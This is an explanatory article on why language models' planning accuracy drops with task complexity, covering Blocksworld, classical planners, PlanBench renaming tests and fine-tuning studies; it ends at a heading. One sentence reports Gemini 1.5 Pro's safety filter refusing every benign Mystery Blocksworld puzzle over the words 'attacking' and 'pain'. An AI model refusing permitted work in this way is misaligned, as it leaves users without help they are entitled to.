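# Why language models' planning accuracy falls as tasks become more complex: retrieval versus systematic reasoning

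## What is planning, and how does searching for a plan differ from recalling one?

Automated planning is the field of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Specialised programs have done this since the early 1970s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have been tried at it only recently, and at first they did badly. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) gave 600 small block-stacking problems to OpenAI's GPT-4, which produced a working plan for 206 of them. Models of that generation often picked a sensible next action but failed to put together a whole plan, and they failed more often as the problems grew. One suspicion was that they were recalling plans from their training text rather than working them out.

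Newer models do much better than GPT-4. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 problems, many of them far larger than those given to GPT-4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. Whether such a model is planning or only recalling at greater length depends on how we define planning and recalling.

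### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. The model produces a plan the same way it produces any other text, one token at a time. The probabilities come from training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at billions or trillions of examples.

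A language model generates text one token at a time, and this process doesn't require it to compare several plans before generating the first step of one. Any comparison has to happen either within the computation that produces a single token or in the generated text.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that asking models to "think step by step" markedly improved their results, though errors can also pile up when a line of reasoning is bad. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

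*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, by rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. DeepSeek didn't show the model examples of good reasoning, but its chains of thought came to include checks on earlier steps and changes of strategy partway through. Planning often requires both, and a model that outputs its plan immediately has no opportunity to do either.

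### A planning problem with three blocks

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The standard test domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux studied it for years because a clear and simple domain lets researchers find out why planning is hard, though they admit in *Blocks World* that it has little practical significance.

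Suppose a hand must stack three blocks into a tower, with A on B and B on C. At the start, C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the hand is empty. The hand has four kinds of action, each with preconditions, which must be true before it can act, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
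|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

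The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No plan can be shorter, because A and B both have to leave the table, C has to come off A before A can move, and moving a block always takes two actions.

The case is famous because the obvious approaches fail. The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. Suppose the hand completes "A on B" first: it moves C aside and puts A on B, and now B is stuck under A and cannot go onto C. Suppose it starts with "B on C" instead. That takes only two actions, and it buries A under both other blocks. The solution is to begin on one part by clearing A, switch to the other, then come back. Early planning programs that finished one part of a goal before starting the next could not do this efficiently. The problem's usual name is Sussman's anomaly, although Gupta and Nau (1992),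 in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with proposing it and Gerald Sussman with making it popular. (They treat lifting and placing a block as one move, so their solution has three moves.)

Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of fact and the actions, and another gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The action of stacking one block on another looks like this:

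```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The logic underneath is small enough to state in full. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, define a state $S$ as a set of facts and an action $o$ as three sets of facts: its preconditions $pre(o)$, the facts it adds $add(o)$ and the facts it deletes $del(o)$. If $pre(o) \subseteq S$, the action leads to the state

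$$(S \cup add(o)) \setminus del(o),$$

and otherwise the result is undefined. A valid plan is a sequence in which every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and every goal fact is true at the end.

Checking validity is therefore mechanical. A validator, usually a program named VAL, steps through the plan and updates the state after each action.

Validity is also a weaker requirement than optimality. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the fewest actions, or the lowest total cost where actions have costs. In one *PlanBench* problem that GPT-4 solved, a red block sat on a blue one, a yellow block sat on an orange one, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-4's plan moved the yellow block to the table, unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one, and then put orange on red. The plan was valid, but it used six actions when four would have been enough. Corrêa and colleagues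 likewise accept any valid plan, so the 245 problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved were counted regardless of plan quality.

### How a planner searches

Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501, and ten in 58,941,091, according to a table in Helmert's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For eighteen blocks, the number exceeds 500 quadrillion. These counts exclude states in which the hand holds a block. *The Forward State Space* (Kvarnström, 2019) includes them and counts 22 reachable states for three blocks and 866 for five. Anyone can draw a map of 22 states and trace a route through it, but drawing one for ten blocks is hopeless.

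A classical planner is a program that finds plans by systematically searching through states, generating only the ones it needs. It starts from the initial state, applies every action whose preconditions hold, and records the resulting states. Then it chooses one of the recorded states and repeats the process. When it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, the actions that led there make up the plan.

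How well the search works depends on which state it extends next. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF chose using an estimate of the distance to the goal, which it got by solving an easier problem in which actions never undo anything. In the table of actions above, this means crossing out the last column. A block that the hand lifts off the table then also stays on the table, and the hand is empty even while it holds something. This is physically impossible, but solutions to the simplified problem are quick to find, and their length serves as the estimate. Every real plan also solves the simplified problem (*The Metric-FF Planning System*, 2011), so the shortest simplified solution is never longer than the shortest real one.

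For the three-block problem, the estimate at the start is 5 actions and the true distance is 6. The simplified solution skips putting C down because, in the simplified problem, the hand still counts as empty after picking C up.

An estimate like this can mislead, and the way a planner recovers is the best illustration of what search is. Greedy best-first search always extends the state with the lowest estimate and never extends the same state twice. LAMA, a classical planner by Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, begins with a refined version of it. Applying the plain rule by hand to the three blocks, with the shortest simplified solution as the estimate, gives these figures:

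| State | Estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start: C on A, B on the table | 5 | 6 |
| B in the hand, C on A | 4 | 7 |
| B on C, C on A | 4 | 8 |
| C in the hand, A and B on the table | 5 | 5 |
| All three on the table | 4 | 4 |
| B in the hand, A and C on the table | 3 | 3 |
| B on C, A on the table | 2 | 2 |

Two actions are possible at the start. Picking up B leads to an estimate of 4 and unstacking C to an estimate of 5, so the program picks up B, which is a mistake. Next it stacks B on C, the tempting move that buries A. From there the only possible action is to take B off again, and that leads to a state the program has already recorded. The branch is finished. The lowest remaining estimate belongs to the state with C in the hand, so the program returns to it, and from there the estimates fall to zero. (With all three blocks on the table, lifting A scores 3 as well, so an unlucky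 tie-break would cost one more detour.)

LAMA also guides its search with landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every solution, such as "A is clear" in the three-block case. It prioritises states that have achieved many of them. After finding one plan, it keeps looking for better ones until it has exhausted the possibilities or someone stops it.

Classical planners also fail when problems get big. Corrêa and colleagues' benchmark includes 45 Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. With 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory for each problem, the planner LAMA solved 28 of them, and two newer planners, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, solved 26 and 29. So a success rate that drops with size doesn't prove that a system isn't searching. The way it fails is better evidence, because a classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, whereas a language model may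 return a confidently worded plan with an impossible action in the middle.

### How hard planning is

Finding a plan is very hard in general. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

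A program can search for a plan without using much memory. To find out whether a plan of at most $N$ steps connects two states, it can try every possible halfway state and run the same check on each half. The nesting is only about $\log N$ levels deep, so the program never has to store many states at once. But it may have to try an astronomical number of halfway states, and $N$ can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Bylander showed that the result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

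Blocksworld is a much easier special case of planning. A planner can put every block on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This method always works, needs at most two moves per block, and takes time proportional to the number of blocks.

Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan, however, is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau proved, which means that no known method is fast on every case as the number of blocks grows. The difficulty comes from a pattern they named deadlock, not from the trap in Sussman's anomaly, which their simple algorithm handles. Suppose A sits on C and D sits on E, and the goal is A on E and D on C. Neither block can go to its place until the other has left, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. With a single deadlock, either block will do. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one well-chosen block may break several at once, and the hard part is finding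 the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all.

Even here, the theorem concerns the worst case. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program just for Blocksworld that finds optimal plans for up to about 150 blocks. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all the benchmark domains of their day, an efficient method could easily find some valid plan.

These theorems do little to explain the early language models' failures, because the *PlanBench* Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and the unstack-and-rebuild recipe gives a valid plan for any of them. For the same reason, newer models' success on Blocksworld doesn't show that they search. A system can solve even enormous Blocksworld problems without searching if it knows the recipe and follows it without mistakes.

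### Four things people mean by "complexity"

Researchers who report that accuracy falls with complexity may mean plan length, the number of choices at each step, the number of objects, or the interaction between goals. These often, but not always, rise together. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) built Blocksworld problems that vary some of them separately.

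Plan length can grow without any hard decisions. Freeing the bottom block of a thousand-block tower takes 1,998 actions, two for each block above it, and all of them are the same chore. For the simpler problems in their collection, where each goal block starts in a tower of its own and the lowest one already stands on the table, Bohnet and colleagues get the optimal length from a formula:

$$L = 2(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k) + 2(k - 1)$$

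Here $L$ is the number of actions, $k$ is the number of goal blocks, and $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the numbers of blocks on top of each goal block at the start. The sum counts the actions needed to clear the goal blocks, and the last term counts the actions needed to place all of them except the lowest, which stays where it is.

The number of choices per step depends on how many towers there are, since an empty hand can lift the top block of any tower. These choices multiply across steps, so three options at each of six steps make 729 possible sequences, and twelve options make almost three million. A planner with a poor estimate may have to search a large share of them.

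Adding objects to a problem doesn't necessarily change its solution. Adding seven idle blocks to the table beside A, B and C raises the number of possible arrangements from 13 to 58,941,091, but the shortest plan is still the same six actions. A language model does have more to read, though. Bohnet and colleagues shuffle the facts in their PDDL files, so "b7 is on b4" and "b4 is on b2" can be separated by many unrelated facts, and a model has to work out how each tower is stacked before it can plan.

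Three blocks are troublesome because the goals interact. Bohnet and colleagues isolated a version of this interaction by putting two goal blocks in each tower, instead of the one used in simpler problems. Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, produced valid plans for about 58% of problems in both cases, so a test that checked only validity would have missed the effect. The share of problems it solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans ran roughly 25 to 35% over the optimal cost.

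### Retrieval and search

Approximate retrieval means producing an answer by recalling and blending patterns similar to the prompt, without working through the alternatives. Search means considering alternative action sequences, tracking where each one leads and abandoning those that fail. The planning literature has discussed Sussman's anomaly for half a century, so a language model could plausibly reproduce its six-step solution from memory. It could also solve the same problem with the letters swapped by recalling that solution and substituting the new letters. The greedy program above found the plan without recalling a solution, by following wrong paths and backtracking.

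Recalling a plan and searching for one are two ends of a range, and much of the interesting behaviour lies between them. Corrêa and colleagues could read the Gemini models' chains of thought, which in Blocksworld often followed the unstack-and-rebuild recipe. A model that follows this recipe has retrieved a method rather than a complete plan. It does more than recall, because it must still track every block exactly, perhaps for hundreds of steps, but it isn't searching, because it never compares alternative courses of action. Classical planners also fall on this range, since a planner with perfect estimates would go straight to the goal without abandoning any path.

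The two ends make different predictions, and most of the experiments on language models rely on them.

As problems get longer, a system that retrieves should fail once the required plan goes beyond anything it can piece together from its training text, though it will probably still output something that looks like a plan. A system that searches should examine more states or write a longer chain of thought, and keep giving valid answers until it runs out of time or memory. The difference is less clear in real systems, because one that searches but makes occasional mistakes will also do worse on longer plans.

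Unfamiliar problems are a better way to tell retrieval from search. The less a problem resembles known ones, the worse retrieval should work, even if the problem is tiny. The difficulty of search depends only on the size and shape of the map, however familiar the problem is.

In principle, renaming is the cleanest way to distinguish search from recall. An obfuscated problem replaces names such as "stack" and "table" with misleading words or random strings but keeps the same logical structure. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, but retrieval that depends on the words should fail. The reasoning models that Corrêa and colleagues tested fell between these two predictions, some much closer to search than others. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 went from 157 solved problems to 93, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went only from 245 to 231.

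However, even a perfect score on renamed problems would not rule out retrieval, because renaming leaves a problem's structure unchanged and a model can recognise that structure. In its chains of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the puzzle behind the random strings, for instance recognising the warehouse game Sokoban from its grid and pushed boxes. It can then draw on whatever it remembers about that puzzle. But recognition cannot fully explain its performance on renamed problems, because on the four domains it never identified, it still solved 134 problems with random names, compared with 141 with the ordinary ones.

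## Why did researchers conclude that language models retrieve plans?

Much of the case for retrieval comes from a research group at Arizona State University led by the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati. In the summer of 2022, the group tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on standard planning problems, and the model did badly. The group repeated the tests with newer models as they came out. Kambhampati explained the results in a 2023 column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He revised the column as *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), which concludes that they cannot.

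### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. A language model takes about the same time to produce each token, however hard the problem is.
2. Planning involves search, and search takes more computation on harder problems.
3. Developers train models to continue text, and nothing in that training obviously calls for search.
4. Models still produce some correct plans, but nearly all of these disappear when researchers change the names in a problem and leave its logic alone.
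5. So the best explanation of the correct plans is approximate retrieval.

In Kambhampati's account, a model retrieves a plan by rebuilding a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces as it goes, rather than by looking up a stored plan as a database would. It can't be relied on to reproduce a text exactly, even one it has seen many times. He compares judging such a system to asking a job candidate why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning the first time an interviewer asked it, but now it mostly tests whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A model trained on the web has been trained on many such lists, so it too may answer correctly without reasoning.

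Kambhampati also separates knowing about plans from assembling them. A model can list what a wedding needs (a venue, caterers, invitations) because the web is full of such lists. A workable plan must also account for steps that block other steps, as stacking B on C blocks access to A in the three-block problem. He thinks many claims that models can plan came from tests where such clashes didn't matter, or where a person quietly fixed them. This would explain why models of that generation could suggest sensible actions and still fail to produce valid plans.

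### Does fixed computation per token rule out planning?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No program can settle every question of this kind, and some that a program can settle take a very long time. A model that replies with one word takes the same time on all of them, so it must be guessing on the hard ones.

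Fixed computation per token does limit what a model can work out when it gives a one-word answer. But a plan is many words long, and the model does a new round of computation for each word. In Blocksworld, the method of unstacking all the blocks and rebuilding the stacks takes time proportional to the number of blocks, and so does writing out the plan. Fixed computation per token therefore can't explain why GPT-4 failed on problems with three to five blocks. The limit matters more when the model has to write the first action immediately and the right choice depends on consequences many steps later.

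A chain of thought loosens the limit further. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written tokens as the only thing that survives from one generation step to the next, so at each step the model has to reconstruct whatever it needs from the text so far. A model that may write as much as it likes can use the text as working memory. It can record where the blocks are, try an action, note that it failed and go back. The total computation then depends on how much the model writes, and reasoning models do write more on longer problems. In the experiments of *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems with extra constraints, the number of thinking tokens rose with the length of the optimal plan.

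Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection in a footnote, where they reply that asking for a chain of thought, or training on step-by-step solutions, changes the original prompt or training. That is true, but it limits their argument to models that answer immediately. Kambhampati added in the slides of a 2024 tutorial, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, that asking a model to "pause" makes no difference.

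Since then the dispute has moved to what the extra text does. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) avoids the phrase "chain of thought" because it implies that the text records thinking. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment from Kambhampati's lab in which replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati now calls the traces "mumblings". If he is right, long chains of thought give a model more computation, but that computation may not be the search the words appear to describe.

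### Does training on text produce only retrieval?

Kambhampati calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and by his count GPT-3.5 was roughly a 3,001-gram model. This is a fair description of the model's input and output, but it explains little about how the model gets from one to the other. A literal n-gram model counts how often each sequence of words occurred in its training text. Hardly any sequence of 3,000 words occurs twice, so those counts would be useless, and the network must make its predictions in some other way.

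That other way could be a loose blending of similar passages, but it could also include something more like calculation, since working out a solution is a good way to predict its next line. The premise is weaker still for reasoning models, because their developers also reward correct answers. So neither the training nor the computation per token settles whether models retrieve plans, and the conclusion depends mostly on what happened when the group changed the names.

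### PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because existing tests used everyday tasks, where planning is hard to distinguish from recall. Their software uses templates to turn PDDL problems into English, then converts the model's answer back so a validator can check it. The 600 Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 actions. Another domain, Logistics, involves moving packages between cities by truck and plane.

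Across eight kinds of test, GPT-4 did well when it could copy the answer. In one test, the prompt contained a problem with its plan, then the same problem with the parts of the goal reordered, so GPT-4 could simply repeat the plan. It succeeded on 461 of 600 problems. It succeeded on 392 when it needed only the first part of a plan it had just seen, and on 206 when the problem was new and the prompt included one solved example.

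This is what one would expect from a system that retrieves plans, though copying is easier than planning for any system. But in a less noticed test, the researchers gave GPT-4 a starting state and a list of legal actions, and asked only what the blocks would look like afterwards. It answered 191 of 600 problems correctly, even though the task requires no search. GPT-4 in 2023 therefore often lost track of where the blocks were, and a system with that weakness will produce bad plans whether or not it considers alternatives.

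### One problem in two wordings

The obfuscated problems in PlanBench include "Mystery Blocksworld", which uses misleading words. Here is one problem in both versions, with red, blue, orange and yellow turned into objects a, b, c and d:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| On top of | Blue is on orange | Object b craves object c |
| On the table | Red, orange, yellow | Planet: a, c, d |
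| Clear | Red, blue, yellow | Province: a, b, d |
| Hand | Empty | Harmony |
| Goal | Orange on blue | Object c craves object b |
| Action 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Action 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Action 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Action 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The Mystery prompt includes every rule. For example, attacking an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", removes all three, and produces "pain". A reader who has never heard of Blocksworld could solve the problem by applying these rules. There is also a random version, which replaces the names of actions and facts with random strings, such as `wio5amhq7814n006` for "feast".

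### Results from GPT-4 to o1

In the earliest results, InstructGPT-3 solved 41 of the 600 plain problems after seeing one solved example. The table below gives later scores without any examples. They come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), except for some of the random-name results, which come from the group's other publications. A dash means the group gave no figure.

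| Model | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, scored 62.6% on the plainly worded problems, the highest of any model without reasoning training. It scored 0.8% on the same problems in Mystery wording. Adding a solved example to the prompt helped a little, but no model without reasoning training reached 5% on the Mystery version.

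The group also gave GPT-4 a dictionary for the Mystery problems. The prompt explained that "province" means clear, "feast" means unstack, and so on, and suggested translating each problem into a blocks problem and translating the plan back. GPT-4 could translate between formats and solved about 35% of plain problems, so its Mystery score should have been close to that, but it was 10%.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were released in September 2024 and did not fit the earlier pattern. o1-preview solved 98% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 53% of the Mystery ones. Valmeekam and colleagues, who had called earlier models approximate retrievers, now wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview also improved on Logistics, solving 94% of 200 problems, and 52%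 when the names in them were replaced with random ones.

Larger problems were harder for o1-preview. It solved just under 24% of 110 plain Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 actions. Most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 actions.

One of the plans the group printed shows how o1-preview could fail. Six blocks stand in a tower that reads A, C, E, F, B, D from the table up, and the goal is a tower that reads E, F, A, C, B, D. The model removed D and then B, and tried to stack B on C. B belongs on C in the finished tower, but C was still under E and F, so the action was impossible. If the model had put B on the table and skipped its next two actions, which stack D on B, the rest of the 22-action plan would have worked. The model had the unstack-and-rebuild recipe nearly right, but it tried to achieve part of the goal too early, much as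 the obvious approaches do in Sussman's anomaly.

The group also gave o1-preview 100 problems with contradictory goals, such as having C on D and D on C. It correctly called 27 of them impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. These results are better evidence about whether the model searches than its success rate is. With so few blocks, a search program can visit every reachable state and confirm that none satisfies the goal, whereas a system that recalls similar problems has mostly solvable ones to draw on. With random names, o1-preview also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

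On Mystery problems, o1-preview's hidden chain of thought grew longer as the shortest plan did, then levelled off. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped its length, which might have lowered the scores. The length also didn't track the number of states that a search program would have to examine. This is evidence against a literal search inside the chain of thought, although a model following a recipe would show the same pattern.

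### What renaming can and cannot prove

If a model solves 376 problems with one set of names but only 5 with another, it depended on the first set of names to solve the other 371. This rules out the explanation that it got the higher score by reading the rules and applying a general method to them.

A collapse on the test could come from a moderate loss of reliability at each step, without the model ever having recalled whole plans. Familiar names help even a solver that reasons. "Holding" implies that the hand is full, and "on the table" describes a position that is easy to picture and update. "Province" and "craves" give no such help, so the solver has to go back to the rules at every step and may make a mistake each time. If a model gets 97% of actions right, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete about 74% of ten-action plans. If unfamiliar names cut its accuracy to 70% of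 actions, it will complete about 3%.

People presumably do worse with the changed names too, but nobody in the group measured how much. Kambhampati's tutorial reports that five volunteers each attempted one Mystery problem and all five succeeded. He had offered them a $15 bonus on top of a $10 payment, since people need a reason to think slowly and deliberately. The study shows that people can solve these problems. But each volunteer attempted only one, and there was no comparison with plainly worded problems, so it can't show whether the names slowed them down or would have caused mistakes over 600 problems.

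Renaming can also introduce difficulties unrelated to planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer any of the Mystery prompts because its safety filter flagged their references to attacking and pain as dangerous content. Random strings add a different difficulty because each one takes up many tokens and the model has to copy it exactly.

The dictionary experiment is harder to explain without retrieval. If unhelpful names were the only problem, giving GPT-4 the helpful ones should have restored most of its plain score. Translation adds work and therefore errors, but a fall from 35% to 10% suggests that GPT-4 couldn't reliably combine two tasks it could do separately. For the models of 2023 and early 2024, retrieval of familiar wording remains the better explanation. The same test gives a mixed result for o1-preview, whose score fell by almost half under misleading words but was still twelve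 times the best earlier Mystery score. The best reasoning models of 2026 lose very little accuracy when the words are misleading.

### Can worked examples teach a method?

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether a prompt can teach a planning method to a model that lacks one. The study used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, none of which are reasoning models. The prompts showed small problems solved step by step, with the reasoning written out, and the models then had to solve larger problems.

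Their main test was about as easy as planning gets. Every block starts on the table and the goal is one tower, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The examples used towers of two and three blocks, and the test towers had 3 to 20. Without examples GPT-4 solved 3.8% of the 261 problems. These are some of the results with different kinds of help:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
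|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| General explanation of valid plans | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Unstack-and-rebuild recipe | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Method for building one tower | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that examples help only when they closely match the problem, but the models did a little better in their tests than this suggests. The general unstack-and-rebuild method gave GPT-4 most of the benefit of the narrower one, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method. The finding about size is better supported. With every prompt, accuracy dropped quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, even though the method for solving them stayed the same.

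When the goal tower was always in alphabetical order, Kambhampati's tutorial reports 12 correct answers out of 12, on problems with 4 to 15 blocks. So the length of the plan can't have been the main obstacle. In an alphabetical tower the next block is always the next letter, and language models continue the alphabet very well. In a shuffled tower the model has to look up the next block in the goal each time.

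Stechly and colleagues also tested tasks outside planning. One was to simplify expressions such as 3/(9−(5+1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different one-step sums can occur, and five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, got all of them right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions, even with worked examples. The researchers infer that accumulating errors couldn't be the cause, because the single steps were perfect, and that the model hadn't learned the procedure. This inference goes too far, because a step in a long expression also includes finding the innermost brackets and copying everything else correctly, and the test of isolated sums covers neither. Performance held up much better on a coin-flipping task, where the model has to say which side is up after a series of flips. It was perfect up to four flips and fell below 90% only at 31.

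### The ReAct study

ReAct is a popular prompting method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions in an environment and receives feedback after each action. Its inventors claimed that the thoughts improve planning. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) tested this claim in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* by altering the two solved examples that a ReAct prompt normally contains. Most of their tests used AlfWorld, a text game about household jobs such as heating food or putting a spray bottle on a toilet.

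They tried many alterations, and three of them bear most directly on retrieval. One replaced the thoughts with a placebo, the advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another replaced words in the examples with synonyms, so that a cabinet became a cupboard, while the actual task kept the original words. The last used examples of a different household job. The figures are success rates in per cent:

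| Model | Standard ReAct | Placebo thoughts | Synonyms | Examples of another job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 30 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 41 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 26.7 | 36.6 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 30 | 50 | 6.6 |

The placebo results varied more across models than Bhambri and colleagues suggest when they call performance comparable. Two of these models did slightly better with empty thoughts, but Claude Opus's successes fell by almost half. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 60 tasks each, so differences of a few points mean little.

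In the last column, every model dropped to single figures, although the household jobs share up to 80% of their actions. Missing commands don't fully explain the drop. The examples teach the model the game's commands, and an example about cleaning won't contain the one for heating, but Bhambri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Instruct also did worse when the examples contained everything it needed. Heating food includes picking it up and putting it somewhere, so a heating example covers the simpler job of putting an object in its place. Given heating examples, the model went from 18% to zero on the simpler job. Its score also fell from 52% to 9% when the examples moved one object and the task was to move two. These models seem to have been following the examples closely, and had trouble when that wasn't enough.

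### What happens when a model trains on plans

Developers can train a model on thousands of examples, far more than a prompt can hold. In an early test, the Arizona group trained GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems and their solutions, but it solved only 122 of 600 test problems. Kambhampati allowed that more data might help, but he thought it would only turn planning into a memory task and wouldn't show that the model could plan.

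If language models retrieve plans, a model trained on plans should do well in the domains it has practised and badly in new ones. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, using a dataset of 40,000 problems from ten planning domains, including Blocksworld. Each problem came with a plan from a classical planner. The model read the PDDL description of the domain and the problem, then wrote a plan.

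On 1,000 new problems from the ten domains it had trained on, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid, including 90 of 100 in Blocksworld. The researchers then gave it 500 problems from two domains it hadn't trained on, Rover and Briefcase, and it solved none of them.

The researchers then trained the model differently, giving it the highest reward when the validator confirmed that a plan was valid and reached the goal. The model no longer gained anything by imitating a particular plan, yet it again scored zero on the new domains, compared with 78.1% on the familiar ones.

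Changes in presentation also affected the results, though erratically. When Belcamino and colleagues gave every problem its own set of meaningless names, in both training and testing, the average score fell to 71.4%. Blocksworld rose to 100%, while a domain called Maintenance fell from 98% to zero. The loss of meaning may not have caused the drop, because the new names also stopped the model from learning what a given name stands for across problems. Removing step numbers and brackets from the plans lowered the Blocksworld score from 90% to 4%. Each of these figures should be read cautiously, because they trained each version only once, and even in the unaltered version the Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three rounds of training.

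The score of zero on new domains is much more robust and fits Kambhampati's prediction, but it supports only a limited conclusion. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, it was trained to write plans directly without a chain of thought, and ten domains may be too few for it to learn a general method. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with random names show that not all language models fail this way.

The small model's failures also don't quite fit simple retrieval. Its plans for Rover and Briefcase consisted mostly of legal actions with the right kinds of objects, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. A model that only replayed old plans would have broken the new rules constantly. The small model had learned something general about applying an action's preconditions, but not about choosing actions that lead toward the goal.

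Even that partial skill can fail on larger problems. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes models that were trained on random sequences of legal Blocksworld moves and then tested on larger problems, with 6 to 10 blocks. The models reached none of the goals, and the probabilities they gave to actions no longer separated legal ones from illegal ones.

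## How much better are models at choosing the next action than at producing a whole plan?

Language models from 2024 were far better at choosing a single action than at producing a whole plan, but the best models of late 2025 are nearly as good at producing whole plans as at choosing single actions. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) posed the same 300 tasks in both forms. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 74% of the single actions right but only 28% of the whole plans. The later GPT-5 got 87% of the actions and 80% of the plans right.

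Matched comparisons like this are rare. Most evidence about single actions comes from separate tests that use different problems and different rules for what counts as correct, so the scores are easy to misread.

### Testing the parts of planning separately

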